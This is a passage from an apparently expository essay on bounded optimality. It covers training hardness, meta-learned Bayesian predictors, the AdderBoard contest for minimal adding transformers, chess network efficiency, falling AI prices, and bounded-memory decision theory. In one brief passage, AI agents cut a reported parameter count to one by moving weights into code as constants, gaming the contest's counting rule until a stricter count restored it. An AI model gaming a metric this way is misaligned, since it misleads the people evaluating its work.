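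The main obstacle for richer classes is computation, not data. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. If each example gives a score between 0 and 1, then by a standard statistical bound, about 9 million random examples are enough to measure the average score of every setting to within 0.025, with 99 percent probability. The setting with the best measured score is then within 0.05 of the true best. But checking every setting would take about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ evaluations, so a practical algorithm has to find a good setting without checking them all.

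For some very simple networks, no efficient algorithm can find the best weights in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of three artificial neurons, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that deciding whether any setting of the weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete. In 2006 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved that, for a single neuron of this type, finding a setting that classifies 51 percent of the examples correctly is NP-hard, even if some setting classifies 99 percent correctly. Always giving the more common answer gets at least 50 percent right, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm may do hardly better.

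These proofs apply to learners that must return a network of the same small type. A learner that may use a larger network can sometimes avoid the difficulty, but bounded optimality assumes a fixed machine, and a larger network may not fit on it or may run too slowly. More importantly, the proofs concern the worst case. They rule out a general guarantee that training finds the best weights, but the hard sets of examples may look nothing like real data, so experiments are needed to tell whether training succeeds in practice.

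### Networks with a known best program

Experimenters can measure how close training comes to the best program when the task is simple enough that mathematicians have solved it. Many of these experiments use *meta-learning*, in which a network trains on a long series of short tasks that differ in some hidden respect. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new task only through its memory of what it has observed so far.

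Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that this training leads to nearly ideal behavior because the network amortizes Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, illustrate the argument with the example of a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 centimeters and wants to predict the length of the next. They assume that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, and that species averages vary around 10 centimeters with a standard deviation of 3. The mean of the three measurements is 14.3 centimeters. Bayesian inference also takes the average across species into account, which lowers the prediction to 13.8.

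Suppose a network trains on measurements from many species. It assigns probabilities to the possible lengths of each next insect, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual length. Bayesian inference with the correct assumptions about insects gets the highest average score possible with the same information. Any other predictor falls short by its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the Bayesian one, a measure of difference that is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. The training score therefore rewards approximating Bayesian inference, although nobody has programmed the network to do so.

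The ideal predictor gets the best score, but training may not find it. The network must be large enough to represent that predictor, and the optimizer must find the right weights. Binz and colleagues knew of no theorem that guarantees the optimizer will find them.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the claim on 14 tasks of 20 steps each. In ten of them, a network had to predict the next observation from a random source. One source was a coin whose bias was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and others produced one of three categories or a continuous quantity. The ideal prediction for the coin gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), which is 0.6 after two heads and one tail.

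The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. It has to balance playing the machine that looks better against learning more about the other. The best strategy is known and can be computed efficiently.

The researchers used recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. For prediction tasks, they summed the KL divergence between the network's probabilities and the ideal ones over the 20 steps, then averaged the totals over 500 episodes. For bandit tasks, they compared rewards, because different sequences of choices can be equally good. They trained ten networks per task and found their behavior "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the ideal agents. The ten networks behaved differently early in training but then converged on the same behavior. In examples from two of the tasks,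 networks trained on 20-step episodes also performed well over 30 steps.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal workings by training a separate small network to translate each agent's internal states into the other's. They then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the trained network to the ideal agent worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained network keeps unnecessary distinctions. The ideal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. The trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, and a translation can't determine which one from the ideal predictor's single state.

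Some of the similarity in internal states is weak evidence about the effects of training, because even untrained networks often had states that translated well. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. Stronger evidence is that the translated states of trained networks also produced nearly the right outputs.

The researchers also tested what happens when the network design excludes the ideal program, by replacing the recurrent networks with ones that received only a fixed number of recent observations. Short windows greatly reduced performance. In some tasks, a window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance, but in others performance stopped improving before reaching the recurrent network's level.

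A network can be large enough to run a good program and still be hard to train. In principle, a network only three units wide could perform well on the prediction tasks. But the smallest networks needed more training and converged less reliably, so the researchers used 32 units for those tasks and 256 for bandits. Part of a network's size may therefore help training find a good program, even if a smaller network could run an equally good one.

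### What transformers confirmed and qualified

Later experiments extended these results to transformers. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that a transformer's predictions generally moved closer to the Bayesian ones as the number of training prompts or the context length increased. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) measured how much structure a transformer can discover.

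In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each sequence used 16 symbols. Every symbol stood for a pair of values, one with 2 possibilities and one with 8, and the two values changed independently. The table linking symbols to pairs was hidden and different in every sequence. A predictor that works out the table can learn two small sets of probabilities instead of one large set. In a related task, symbols stood for pairs of values with 8 possibilities each, and the table stayed the same throughout training. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the symbols in the test sequences without giving the predictors any sign of the change.

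The table shows the extra loss after 1,024 symbols, in bits per symbol, compared with a predictor given the exact process that generates the sequence. Where two values appear, they come from two training runs.

| Test | Bayesian predictor | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden table, 2 layers | 0.038 | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Hidden table, 8 layers and more training | 0.038 | 0.040 and 0.040 |
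| Fixed table, symbols scrambled in the test, 2 layers | 2.299 | 2.309 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs loses 0.124 bits on the hidden-table task, so the two-layer transformers had gained nothing from the hidden structure. The eight-layer transformers came very close to the ideal, but they also had more training. This comparison alone therefore does not show whether the smaller design had no good program available or the optimizer failed to find it. With the fixed table and unscrambled symbols, using four layers reduced the largest gap from 0.124 bits to under 0.05 with the same amount of training data, so the design mattered in that case.

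In the scrambled test, the conditions of use differed from those in training. The transformer lost more than 2 bits per symbol, and so did the Bayesian predictor that assumed the training conditions. The transformer was nearly optimal for its training environment, and getting closer to that optimum would not have helped it in the new one.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, found the same effect with a subtler change. Their transformers had to infer a hidden formula relating five inputs to an output. A prompt could contain worked examples, a description giving the formula's approximate coefficients, or both. The researchers measured a description's value as the number of examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. When descriptions were always about the right formula in both training and testing, a fairly precise one was worth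 14.3 examples to the transformer and 16.1 to the ideal predictor. This was the largest shortfall they found when training and testing conditions matched.

Other transformers were trained on descriptions that were about the wrong formula 10 percent of the time. They learned to give descriptions a weight of about 0.88, close to the ideal of 0.9. When every description in the test was right, the ideal weight was 1, but the transformers still used 0.88 and got only 60 percent of the available benefit. With no examples in the prompt, nothing indicated that descriptions had become more reliable. The opposite change, from perfectly reliable descriptions in training to 90 percent reliable ones in testing, reduced performance only slightly.

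There is also a theoretical argument that the type of network matters. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) studies networks that carry a compact, selectively updated summary from one token to the next. It proves that training drives them toward the Bayesian optimum, and that on certain tasks they do better than a transformer that merely fits a rule to the examples in its context. A trained transformer need not work that way, so the comparison does not cover all transformers. Feder and Urbanke's largest transformers came within 0.01 bits per token of the optimum on tasks with hidden structure.

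### Training with a limit on description length

In most of these experiments, the researchers wanted networks large enough to run the ideal program. In such networks, perfect rationality and bounded optimality lead to the same behavior, so the results provide little evidence about what training finds when the ideal program does not fit. Marcel Binz and his collaborators addressed this by limiting the network's *description length*, the amount of information needed to store its weights.

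The method trains a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. A weight that can vary widely without harming performance needs little precision, so it takes few bits to store. The number of bits is the KL divergence between the trained distribution and a default one chosen beforehand. Suppose the default for a weight is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the default takes no bits. Centering the distribution on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes about 1.2 bits, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises that to about 3.3 bits.

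In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022), this cost enters the training objective as a penalty. The algorithm minimizes

expected prediction loss + β × KL(trained distribution of the weights, default distribution)

When β = 0, storage carries no penalty, and the penalty grows with β. The default strongly favors weights of zero, so when β is large the network keeps only its most useful connections.

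Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments to judge which of two options was better, based on four numerical attributes of each. Each task consisted of ten choices with feedback after each one, and the importance of each attribute changed from one task to the next. They then examined how the networks weighted the attributes.

| What the environment revealed | Strategy of the network with a storage penalty | People best described by that kind of strategy |
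|---|---|---|
| The order of importance of the attributes | Use only the most important attribute | 23 of 28 |
| That higher values are always better | Add up all attributes with equal weight | 24 of 24 |
| Neither | Weight each attribute separately | 22 of 27 |

The first two strategies are well-known heuristics that psychologists had proposed as models of human choice. Networks trained without the penalty only tended toward them, mainly in the early choices of a task, so the heuristics depended on the limit as well as the environment. The last column comes from experiments in which students bet on contests between aliens. In the third experiment, the researchers cut the number of attributes to two because many people had done little better than chance with four.

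Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, used a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Their algorithm maximizes expected reward subject to KL ≤ C, which corresponds more directly to a machine with limited memory. They trained networks on two-armed bandits with limits from 1 to 10,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 100 nats, the networks chose rather noisily and relied only on which arm seemed better. With more storage, they increasingly took account of uncertainty, mostly in a way that resembled Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best. This family of networks described 32 of 44 people better than any standard strategy did. In an earlier version of the work, *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) found that networks with different storage penalties fit different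 people best.

The match with people is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because the researchers fitted β, the strength of the limit, to people's choices. In all three alien experiments, people whose choices matched shorter programs also decided faster. That finding does not depend on the fit alone, because the researchers did not use response times to choose β.

The more relevant result for trained policies is that a limit during training led to simplifications suited to the environment, not just more mistakes. But nobody has shown that these networks were the best possible within their limits. The default distribution also affects which programs count as short, so a different default might favor different heuristics. And a limit on description length restricts only a program's storage, not the time or working memory needed to run it. Other researchers have restricted working memory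 instead. Binz and colleagues describe a study by Ishita Dasgupta and others in which a network with a single hidden unit reproduced several human biases, including ignoring how common something is when judging whether it is present (base-rate neglect).

### From small tasks to large models

The experiments with known optima show that ordinary training can find an excellent program without anyone specifying it. That makes the hardness results less discouraging, since at least some natural tasks are not like the worst case. But the tasks are very small. A network that makes 20 predictions about a coin may encounter about a million different histories, but the ideal rule depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, which have just 210 possible combinations. The researchers could also generate as many training episodes as they wanted from exactly the distribution used for testing.

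Large language models have neither advantage. Their training data covers some situations heavily and others hardly at all, and users give them tasks that appear nowhere in it. Mikulik and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold only when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They warned that one or both conditions may fail in more complex cases. If training cannot reach the optimal policy, their theory does not predict which of the remaining policies it will produce, or how close that policy will be to the best of them.

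Nguyen and colleagues also tested pretrained language models that had not been trained on the formula task, and stated in the prompt how precise and reliable the descriptions were. When the models answered without reasoning, they all made far too little use of very precise descriptions. With reasoning enabled, most of them came close to the Bayesian predictor, so their weights supported nearly ideal answers when they could use more computation. The failure without reasoning could mean that one pass through the network is too little computation for the problem, in which case it does not count against the models under bounded optimality. It could also mean that training never found weights that solve the problem in one pass. Comparing the models with the Bayesian predictor cannot distinguish these explanations, because that predictor is the ideal for the task, not the best program for a machine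 that has to answer immediately.

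## Gaps shown by better programs on the same budget

Large networks have no known best program to serve as a yardstick, unlike the networks that learned to predict coin tosses. But any better program l′ for the same machine, environments and goal sets a minimum for the optimality gap of the program l that the machine runs:

V(l_opt) − V(l) ≥ V(l′) − V(l)

For the mail sorter with a single 5-second network, the 2-second network shows a gap of at least 0.174, and running a 1-second network and then a 3-second one raises this minimum to 0.244. Later discoveries can only raise it. The minimum holds whether someone trained the better program for longer or worked out its weights by hand. Failing to find a better program doesn't prove that none exists.

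If a smaller program does equally well, the larger one wastes resources. But a program that gets every answer right has no gap in value unless the goal penalizes the use of memory or time. The waste matters when the machine could use the spare capacity to do better, or when it is too small to run the larger program.

### The smallest transformer that can add

In 2026 the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train as small a transformer as they could to add two 10-digit numbers. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters (adjustable numbers), and Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to everyone in a contest called AdderBoard.

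An entry must get at least 99 percent of 10,000 random additions right. It must use attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input, and write the sum one digit at a time. The code that runs the network must be generic, so that the network does the arithmetic. Entrants may train the weights with any general-purpose algorithm or set them by hand, and trained and hand-set entries have separate rankings.

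By April 2026, the leaderboard listed a trained network with 62 parameters and a hand-set one with 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already described a trained network with 57. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-set design with 5 parameters, which an AI agent worked out from the rules in 8 minutes for $1.05.

| Network | How it got its weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
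|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first attempt | Training | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's first attempt | Training | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Best trained entry, April 2026 | Training | 62 | 100% |
| Zarechnev | Training | 57 | 100% |
| Best hand-set entry, April 2026 | By hand | 10 | 100% |
| Santhanalakshmi Ganesan | By an AI agent, without training | 5 | 100% |

The 5-parameter network starts with the ones column. In each column, one part of its attention averages the two digits to be added. Another part compares the previous column's two digits with the digit the network wrote there. If the previous column's two digits were 7 and 5, they sum to 12 and the network wrote 2, or 3 if a carry came in, so the difference is 10 or 9. If they were 3 and 4, nothing carries over and the difference is 0 or −1. One threshold between these values detects every carry, so the network never has to trace a carry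 back through earlier columns.

Codex's network has a proven accuracy gap of about 0.96 percentage points from the best program of its size, because all the smaller networks in the table fit within 1,644 parameters and made no errors in testing. Claude Code's network has no such gap, since it also got every test addition right, but it is more than 1,200 times the size of the smallest known adder. The constant k from asymptotic bounded optimality measures this kind of waste. For Zarechnev's network, k is at least 57/5, or about 11, measured in parameters.

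The contest also shows that a failed search is weak evidence of a limit. Several participants found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, but the real limit is at least 14 times lower. Zarechnev called 36 to 40 parameters the "representational floor" because hand-set adders of that size existed. Those adders showed only that 36 to 40 parameters were enough, and much smaller hand-set adders soon followed.

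Training caused some of the early failures. A carry that passes through many columns, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, is very rare among random additions. In one version of Zarechnev's training, 30 percent of the early examples involved many carries, and the share fell whenever accuracy rose. Only about one in ten runs of a 75-parameter model learned to add. Zarechnev then raised the starting share to 80 percent and reduced it on a fixed schedule, and all three runs of a 74-parameter model succeeded. At the earlier success rate, all three would succeed only about once in 1,000 attempts. The design had barely changed, so good weights were probably available in the earlier runs too.

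The test barely measures performance on these rare cases. A carry passes through a column only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A set of 10,000 random additions therefore has only about a 20 percent chance of including a carry that passes through five or more columns in a row. The contest adds ten special cases for this reason. A network could still qualify while failing on many long carries, but this would hardly matter to a user who adds random numbers.

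### What the parameter counts leave out

The records depend heavily on what counts as a parameter. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a designer's account of his or her own entry with hand-set weights, gives several totals for much the same network. It has 95 parameters if every nonzero number counts and 36 if simple copying operations aren't counted. Reusing some of the numbers for a second purpose reduces the total to 28.

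AdderBoard counts a shared weight only once. Zarechnev's network uses one block of 10 weights for three purposes, which saves storage but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. The contest also doesn't count fixed numbers that mark positions in the input. Zarechnev chose four of these after seeing which values an earlier network had learned, and set six others to zero. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest that counts frozen values and most stored tables. Under that rule, the 57-parameter network could be counted as having 67 or more parameters.

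In the extreme case, an entrant could move all the weights into the code. The AI agents in Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's project did something like this in their next session, when they got the count down to one parameter by rewriting four weights as constants in the program. A stricter count restored the total to 5. The machine has to store such constants wherever they are written, so the natural measure for bounded optimality is the length of the whole program in bits, including the code that defines the network.

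Measuring size in bits instead of parameters can change the ranking. The hand-set 36-parameter adder keeps a running sum in a single internal value, which requires at least 11 decimal digits of precision. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about 7, so the network uses 64-bit numbers, and its parameters take up 2,304 bits. The trained network's 57 parameters, at 32 bits each, take up only 1,824 bits, although many of the hand-set values are simple, such as 1, and could be stored in far fewer bits.

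The trained and hand-set networks also have different designs. The designer of the 36-parameter adder doubts that training could find its weights, partly because the network produces extremely large outputs that would make training unstable. So the 57 to 5 ratio doesn't isolate how far training falls short on a fixed design. A cleaner test would be to hand-set better weights for a design that someone had already trained. The records do show that networks with 5 parameters, under AdderBoard's counting rules, can add, so any trained network of that size that can't add has a gap.

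### A chess network with one-thirtieth of the computation

Chess is a harder test than addition. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) compared their networks directly with those that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search. Each of their networks played 1,000 games against Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, whose rating they fixed at its published value of 2299.

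| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe and Chalmers, 243M weights, one pass | 2347 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
| Same network, one pass per legal move | 2385 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270M weights | 2299 | 93.5% | 427 billion |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 6M weights, one pass | 2105 | 65.3% | 0.2 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9M weights | 2007 | 85.5% | 14.2 billion |

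The 243M network is rated 48 Elo points above the older 270M one, which corresponds to scoring about 57 percent in a match. It has fewer weights and uses about one thirty-third of the operations, so it fits within the older network's budget for memory and computation. The older network is therefore at least 48 Elo points below the best program possible on that budget.

Most of the saving comes from rating all the legal moves in one pass, as Monroe and Chalmers' network does. Ruoss and colleagues' network evaluates each move separately. Monroe and Chalmers assume an average of 20 legal moves, so this difference accounts for a factor of 20. Their network also uses less computation per pass, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. When it also evaluates every move separately, it uses 20 times as much computation and gains only 38 points.

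Part of the improvement in the network itself comes from how it represents the relationship between squares. Language models often give nearby words the most weight, but a bishop can attack a distant square on its diagonal and can't attack the square next to it in its row. Monroe and Chalmers let the network learn a separate set of numbers for each of these relationships. In a test on 6M networks, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 57.44 to 59.27 percent, compared with giving each square a learned label. That gain of 1.83 points is slightly more than the roughly 1.5 points gained by doubling a network of that size. They did not repeat this test on the large network.

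The training also differed. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million games that an earlier transformer played against itself, searching 600 positions per move, instead of human games scored by Stockfish. They also trained the network to predict several additional quantities. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the 48 points came from the design and how much from the data. The gap still counts under bounded optimality, whatever its cause, because the standard compares finished programs.

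Whether a comparison shows a gap can depend on the goal. Monroe and Chalmers's 6M network is rated 98 points above the 9M network while using about one sixty-sixth of the computation, so the 9M network plays games less well than its budget allows. But the 6M network solves far fewer puzzles, so it doesn't show a gap for puzzles. The result can also depend on whether the budget limits computation or memory. The 243M network is rated 340 points above the 9M network and needs slightly fewer operations, but it would not fit on a machine with room for only 9 million weights.

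### What falling prices reveal

Nobody has built a program with hand-set parameters that rivals a large language model, so the best evidence of gaps in these models is that later models match their scores with much less compute.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about $0.0004 per question. The price of a given score falls 75-fold per year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold per year after two years.

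A lower price doesn't have to mean a better program. The price of an answer is a product of three factors:

price = (operations per answer) × (hardware cost per operation) × (seller's markup)

Only the number of operations depends on the program. Cheaper chips reduce the hardware cost, and competition reduces the markup. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium when a level of performance is new and lose it as rivals catch up. That would explain part of the early fall in price without any change in the programs.

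In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices from April 2024 to October 2025 to try to isolate the effect of better programs. Among the models with the best combinations of price and performance, the price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold per year. They then looked only at open-weight models, because any company can download and run them, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, a fall of about 3-fold per year remained.

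At that rate, better programs would account for a factor of about 5 over 18 months, far less than the more than 700-fold fall from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna. But the rate is an average, and Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell much faster at high scores than at low ones. The estimate also depends on how well open-weight prices reflect costs. The gains that remain after these corrections can include better software for running the same weights, which improves the program on the chip but not the network.

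If the estimate is roughly right, a typical model from two years earlier used about nine times as many operations as its score required. That many operations would also have been enough for a higher score. This is strong evidence of a gap on the benchmark's tasks, though a model that uses fewer operations to match an older one in science may know less about other subjects. It may also need more memory. Gundlach and colleagues mention mixture-of-experts designs as one possible reason for the fall, and these designs save operations but not memory.

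The method can't prove that the best current model has a gap, because no better program exists yet to compare it with. But past models were overtaken so quickly that it would be surprising if current ones were close to the best programs their hardware could run.

### Distillation and pruning

Distillation trains a network to reproduce the output of another system, usually a larger or slower one. It can show that a network could perform better without any change to its design. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-weight network to solve mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning brought its score on a 2024 competition to 47 percent, while training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, brought it to 72.6 percent. The network therefore had better possible weights than the ones reinforcement learning found. The comparison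 fixes the number of weights, but not how much reasoning each version writes before it answers.

Pruning removes weights that a trained network hardly uses. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed about nine tenths of the weights in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and retrained the rest without losing accuracy. One AdderBoard entrant used a related method, compressing a trained 311-parameter adder to 275 parameters by simplifying its tables of weights, and accuracy fell only from 99.999 to 99.98 percent. Zarechnev found that one row of weights in a 74-parameter adder had shrunk almost to zero, and left that row out of the next version's design.

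These results show that trained networks can contain much unused capacity. The pruned version is usually no more accurate than the original, so the results don't show that the original could have been more accurate. They also don't prove that it was slower than necessary, because many chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Some of the extra weights may have made training easier, as in the prediction tasks where Mikulik and colleagues used far larger networks than the problem required.

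### Should training costs count?

A developer might object that all these comparisons ignore the resources needed to find the better program. DeepSeek's smaller network did better only because the company had already trained a much larger one. On this view, a trained network should be compared with the best program that its developer could have found with the same training budget.

This is a coherent standard, but it is different from bounded optimality. Let V_B be the highest expected value that any training procedure costing at most B can achieve. The gap then has two parts:

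V(l_opt) − V(l) = [V(l_opt) − V_B] + [V_B − V(l)]

The first part is the loss from having a limited training budget. The second is the loss from using that budget badly, excluding the effect of good or bad luck in a particular run. Bounded optimality counts both losses against the policy, while the developer's standard does not count the first.

Better programs can also prove gaps under the developer's standard. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to build the best predictor of web text with at most 10 minutes of training on eight H100 chips and 16 megabytes for the weights and code together. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the network's predictions, so lower was better. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.22, and the best entry in a category for experimental methods scored 1.12, so the baseline was not the best that 10 minutes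 of training could find.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's AI agents found a similar improvement with at most 20 million weights, a billion training tokens and half an hour on one H100. They lowered the score on web text from 1.3376 to 1.2716 bits per byte, partly by passing the data through the same four blocks twice. Reusing the blocks kept the network under the weight limit but added computation. The final design does roughly 1.7 times as much computation per token in its main layers as the previous version, so the result would not prove a gap if the budget limited computation during use.

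In both examples, it is unclear what belongs in the training budget. A winning run in OpenAI's contest took 10 minutes, but more than 1,000 people spent eight weeks looking for good methods, with $1 million of donated computing. If the budget includes all that work, the baseline took far fewer resources to find than the entries that beat it. Counting only the final run leaves out the work of discovering a good method, much as bounded optimality leaves out the work of training.

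For the adders, it is even less clear what the budget should include. Zarechnev's 57-parameter network trains in about five minutes on one graphics chip, but finding its design took nine research sessions. An AI agent designed the 5-parameter network for about a dollar, so the expense of searching for a smaller design doesn't justify the larger network, unless that expense includes training the agent.

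The developer's standard also has to specify which training methods count. If it allows only methods known at the time, the verdict depends on the date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, although the estimates are very uncertain. The same network could be as good as its budget allowed one year and well below that the next. If the standard allows every possible method, V_B is as hard to know as the value of the best program. Searching for the best training method also uses resources, and counting them brings back the regress that bounded optimality avoids by leaving out the resources used in design.

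The more serious problem is that the standard would excuse too much. Suppose a developer trains a chess network for an hour, and it regularly gives away its queen. It may be the best network anyone could have produced in an hour. But the same chip could run a network that plays at grandmaster level, so the chip's limits don't explain the blunders. The training budget is relevant to whether the developer used the hour well, but finding out which mistakes the hardware makes unavoidable requires the original standard. Under that standard, a mistake counts as a fault whenever other weights would avoid it without worsening the rest of the network's performance.

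## Which lapses from ideal rationality the standard excuses

Bounded optimality excuses a lapse from ideal choice only if every feasible program that removes the lapse does worse overall. The test compares whole programs, so it can excuse a single bad action. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe a game in which a player sees a large odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. An ideal reasoner always gives the right answer. A person with pencil and paper should pass on a 30-digit number, even if it happens to be prime. A program that always says "prime" would do better on that number without any computation, but it would lose $1,000 on every composite number. A program that always says "composite" would lose about $27 per game on average, because about 3 percent of 30-digit odd numbers are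 prime.

Whether the standard excuses passing on every 30-digit number depends on the machine. Passing is sensible for a person without a computer, but it is a fault in a laptop, which can test very quickly whether such a number is prime. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, therefore have to assume that the player has no computer.

Bounded optimality may excuse a chess program that blunders in one strange position, because if memory is full, storing the right move for that position would displace something more useful. The standard is less likely to excuse repeated blunders in a common type of position, because a short rule that prevents them helps in many games and may take up no more memory than the single stored move.

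The clearest evidence that the standard does not excuse a lapse is that the program performs better when the lapse is fixed and the rest of the program is left unchanged. A completely different program that performs better is weaker evidence, because its advantage might have nothing to do with the lapse, and even the best program might have the same lapse.

### The price of consistency

Suppose a program has circular preferences, like the academic who paid for three swaps and ended up with her original contract. A check that catches every such inconsistency would reduce the program's utility by 0.01 per decision. Without the check, someone exploits the program once in 10,000 decisions, and it loses 50 units of utility each time. The expected loss from exploitation is 50/10,000 = 0.005 per decision, which is half the loss from running the check.

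If an adversary raises the rate to once in 1,000 decisions, the expected loss is 0.05 and the check is well worth running. Running the check and skipping it are equally good at a rate of once in 5,000. The rate depends partly on the program, since people who discover that it is easy to exploit will come back.

So far the program can only check everything or do nothing. It could instead keep a short record of past trades and refuse to pay to get back something it gave up. Suppose this costs 0.001 per decision and prevents 90 percent of the losses. The table shows the total cost per decision, including the remaining losses.

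| Response | Exploited once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000 | Once in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Remember past trades | 0.0015 | 0.006 | 0.051 |
| Check every decision | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even at the lowest rate of attempted exploitation, the standard doesn't excuse a program that does nothing to prevent it, because remembering past trades would leave the program better off. An evaluator who considered only the full check would have missed this. If the program keeps a record, the standard excuses its remaining losses unless someone tries to exploit it more than about once in 560 decisions. Above that rate, the full check is the best choice.

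### Stubborn and conflicting beliefs

Limited memory can make it sensible to ignore evidence. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003; final version in *Econometrica*, 2014) proved this for a simple problem. In the problem, the world is in one of two equally likely conditions, high or low, and the condition never changes. Signals arrive one at a time, and each is correct with probability ρ > 1/2. After each signal, there is a small chance that the decision-maker must stop and say which condition is true.

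An ideal reasoner counts the signals of each kind. Wilson's decision-maker can't, because its memory has only N possible states, arranged in a line from most confident in "low" to most confident in "high". Each signal can move it one step along the line. Wilson proved that if N is at least 3 and the series of signals is likely to be long, the best program almost never leaves the two end states. When it reaches one, it ignores contrary signals with a probability close to 1, but occasionally takes a step back at random. Its chance of being right in the end approaches

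1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N − 1))

The table compares this program with two simpler ones when each signal is correct 60 percent of the time. The figures for a program that responds to every signal follow from Wilson's model but are not in the paper.

| Memory states | Never leaves an end state | Responds to every signal | Leaves an end state rarely, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
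| 5 | 69.2% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 77.1% | 80.0% | 91.9% |

An ideal reasoner would almost always be right after a long series of observations. The limited program does best by making most of its decisions in the end states, where its information is most reliable. If it never left those states, it would waste all later evidence.

The best program can look foolish over a short period. If it has three memory states and starts in the middle one, a single signal is enough to make it ignore contrary evidence for a long time. Wilson also describes two decision-makers with four memory states each, who start in states 2 and 3 and receive the same three signals: low, high, high. The first moves down to state 1 and will probably stay there. The second moves down to state 2 and then up to states 3 and 4. Each ends up more confident in its original opinion. If they were copies of one program in different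 conversations, the program would hold conflicting beliefs.

This excuse covers few modern machines. A 10-bit counter has 1,024 states, and by Wilson's formula its error rate would be less than one in 10¹⁸⁰. Limited memory therefore doesn't excuse the errors of a computer that has to settle only one such question. The excuse is more plausible for a machine that has to keep track of an enormous number of questions with very little memory for each.

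It also depends on the facts staying the same. Halpern and colleagues studied a similar problem in which the world can change, and point out that end states should then be easy to leave. In one of their examples, the world changes on average once in 1,000 rounds, and even an agent that always knew the world's current condition could average only 0.5 points per round. A program with 5 memory states averaged more than 0.4, and one with 2 states averaged more than 0.15.

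Even a program with unlimited memory may have good reason to stop looking at evidence. Halpern and Pass show that a small penalty for reading each signal is enough. Suppose a right answer scores 1, each signal is correct 60 percent of the time, and the penalty for reading one is 0.01. The best rule is then to read until one answer is ahead by four signals. This takes an average of 13.4 signals and gives the right answer 83.5 percent of the time, for an average score of 0.701. Waiting for a lead of five raises accuracy to 88.4 percent but lowers the average score to 0.692. After stopping, the program ignores all further evidence, however strongly it favors the other answer. If the penalty falls to 0.001, the best lead rises to 11, and a program that still stops at four scores about 0.11 less on average than one that waits for 11.

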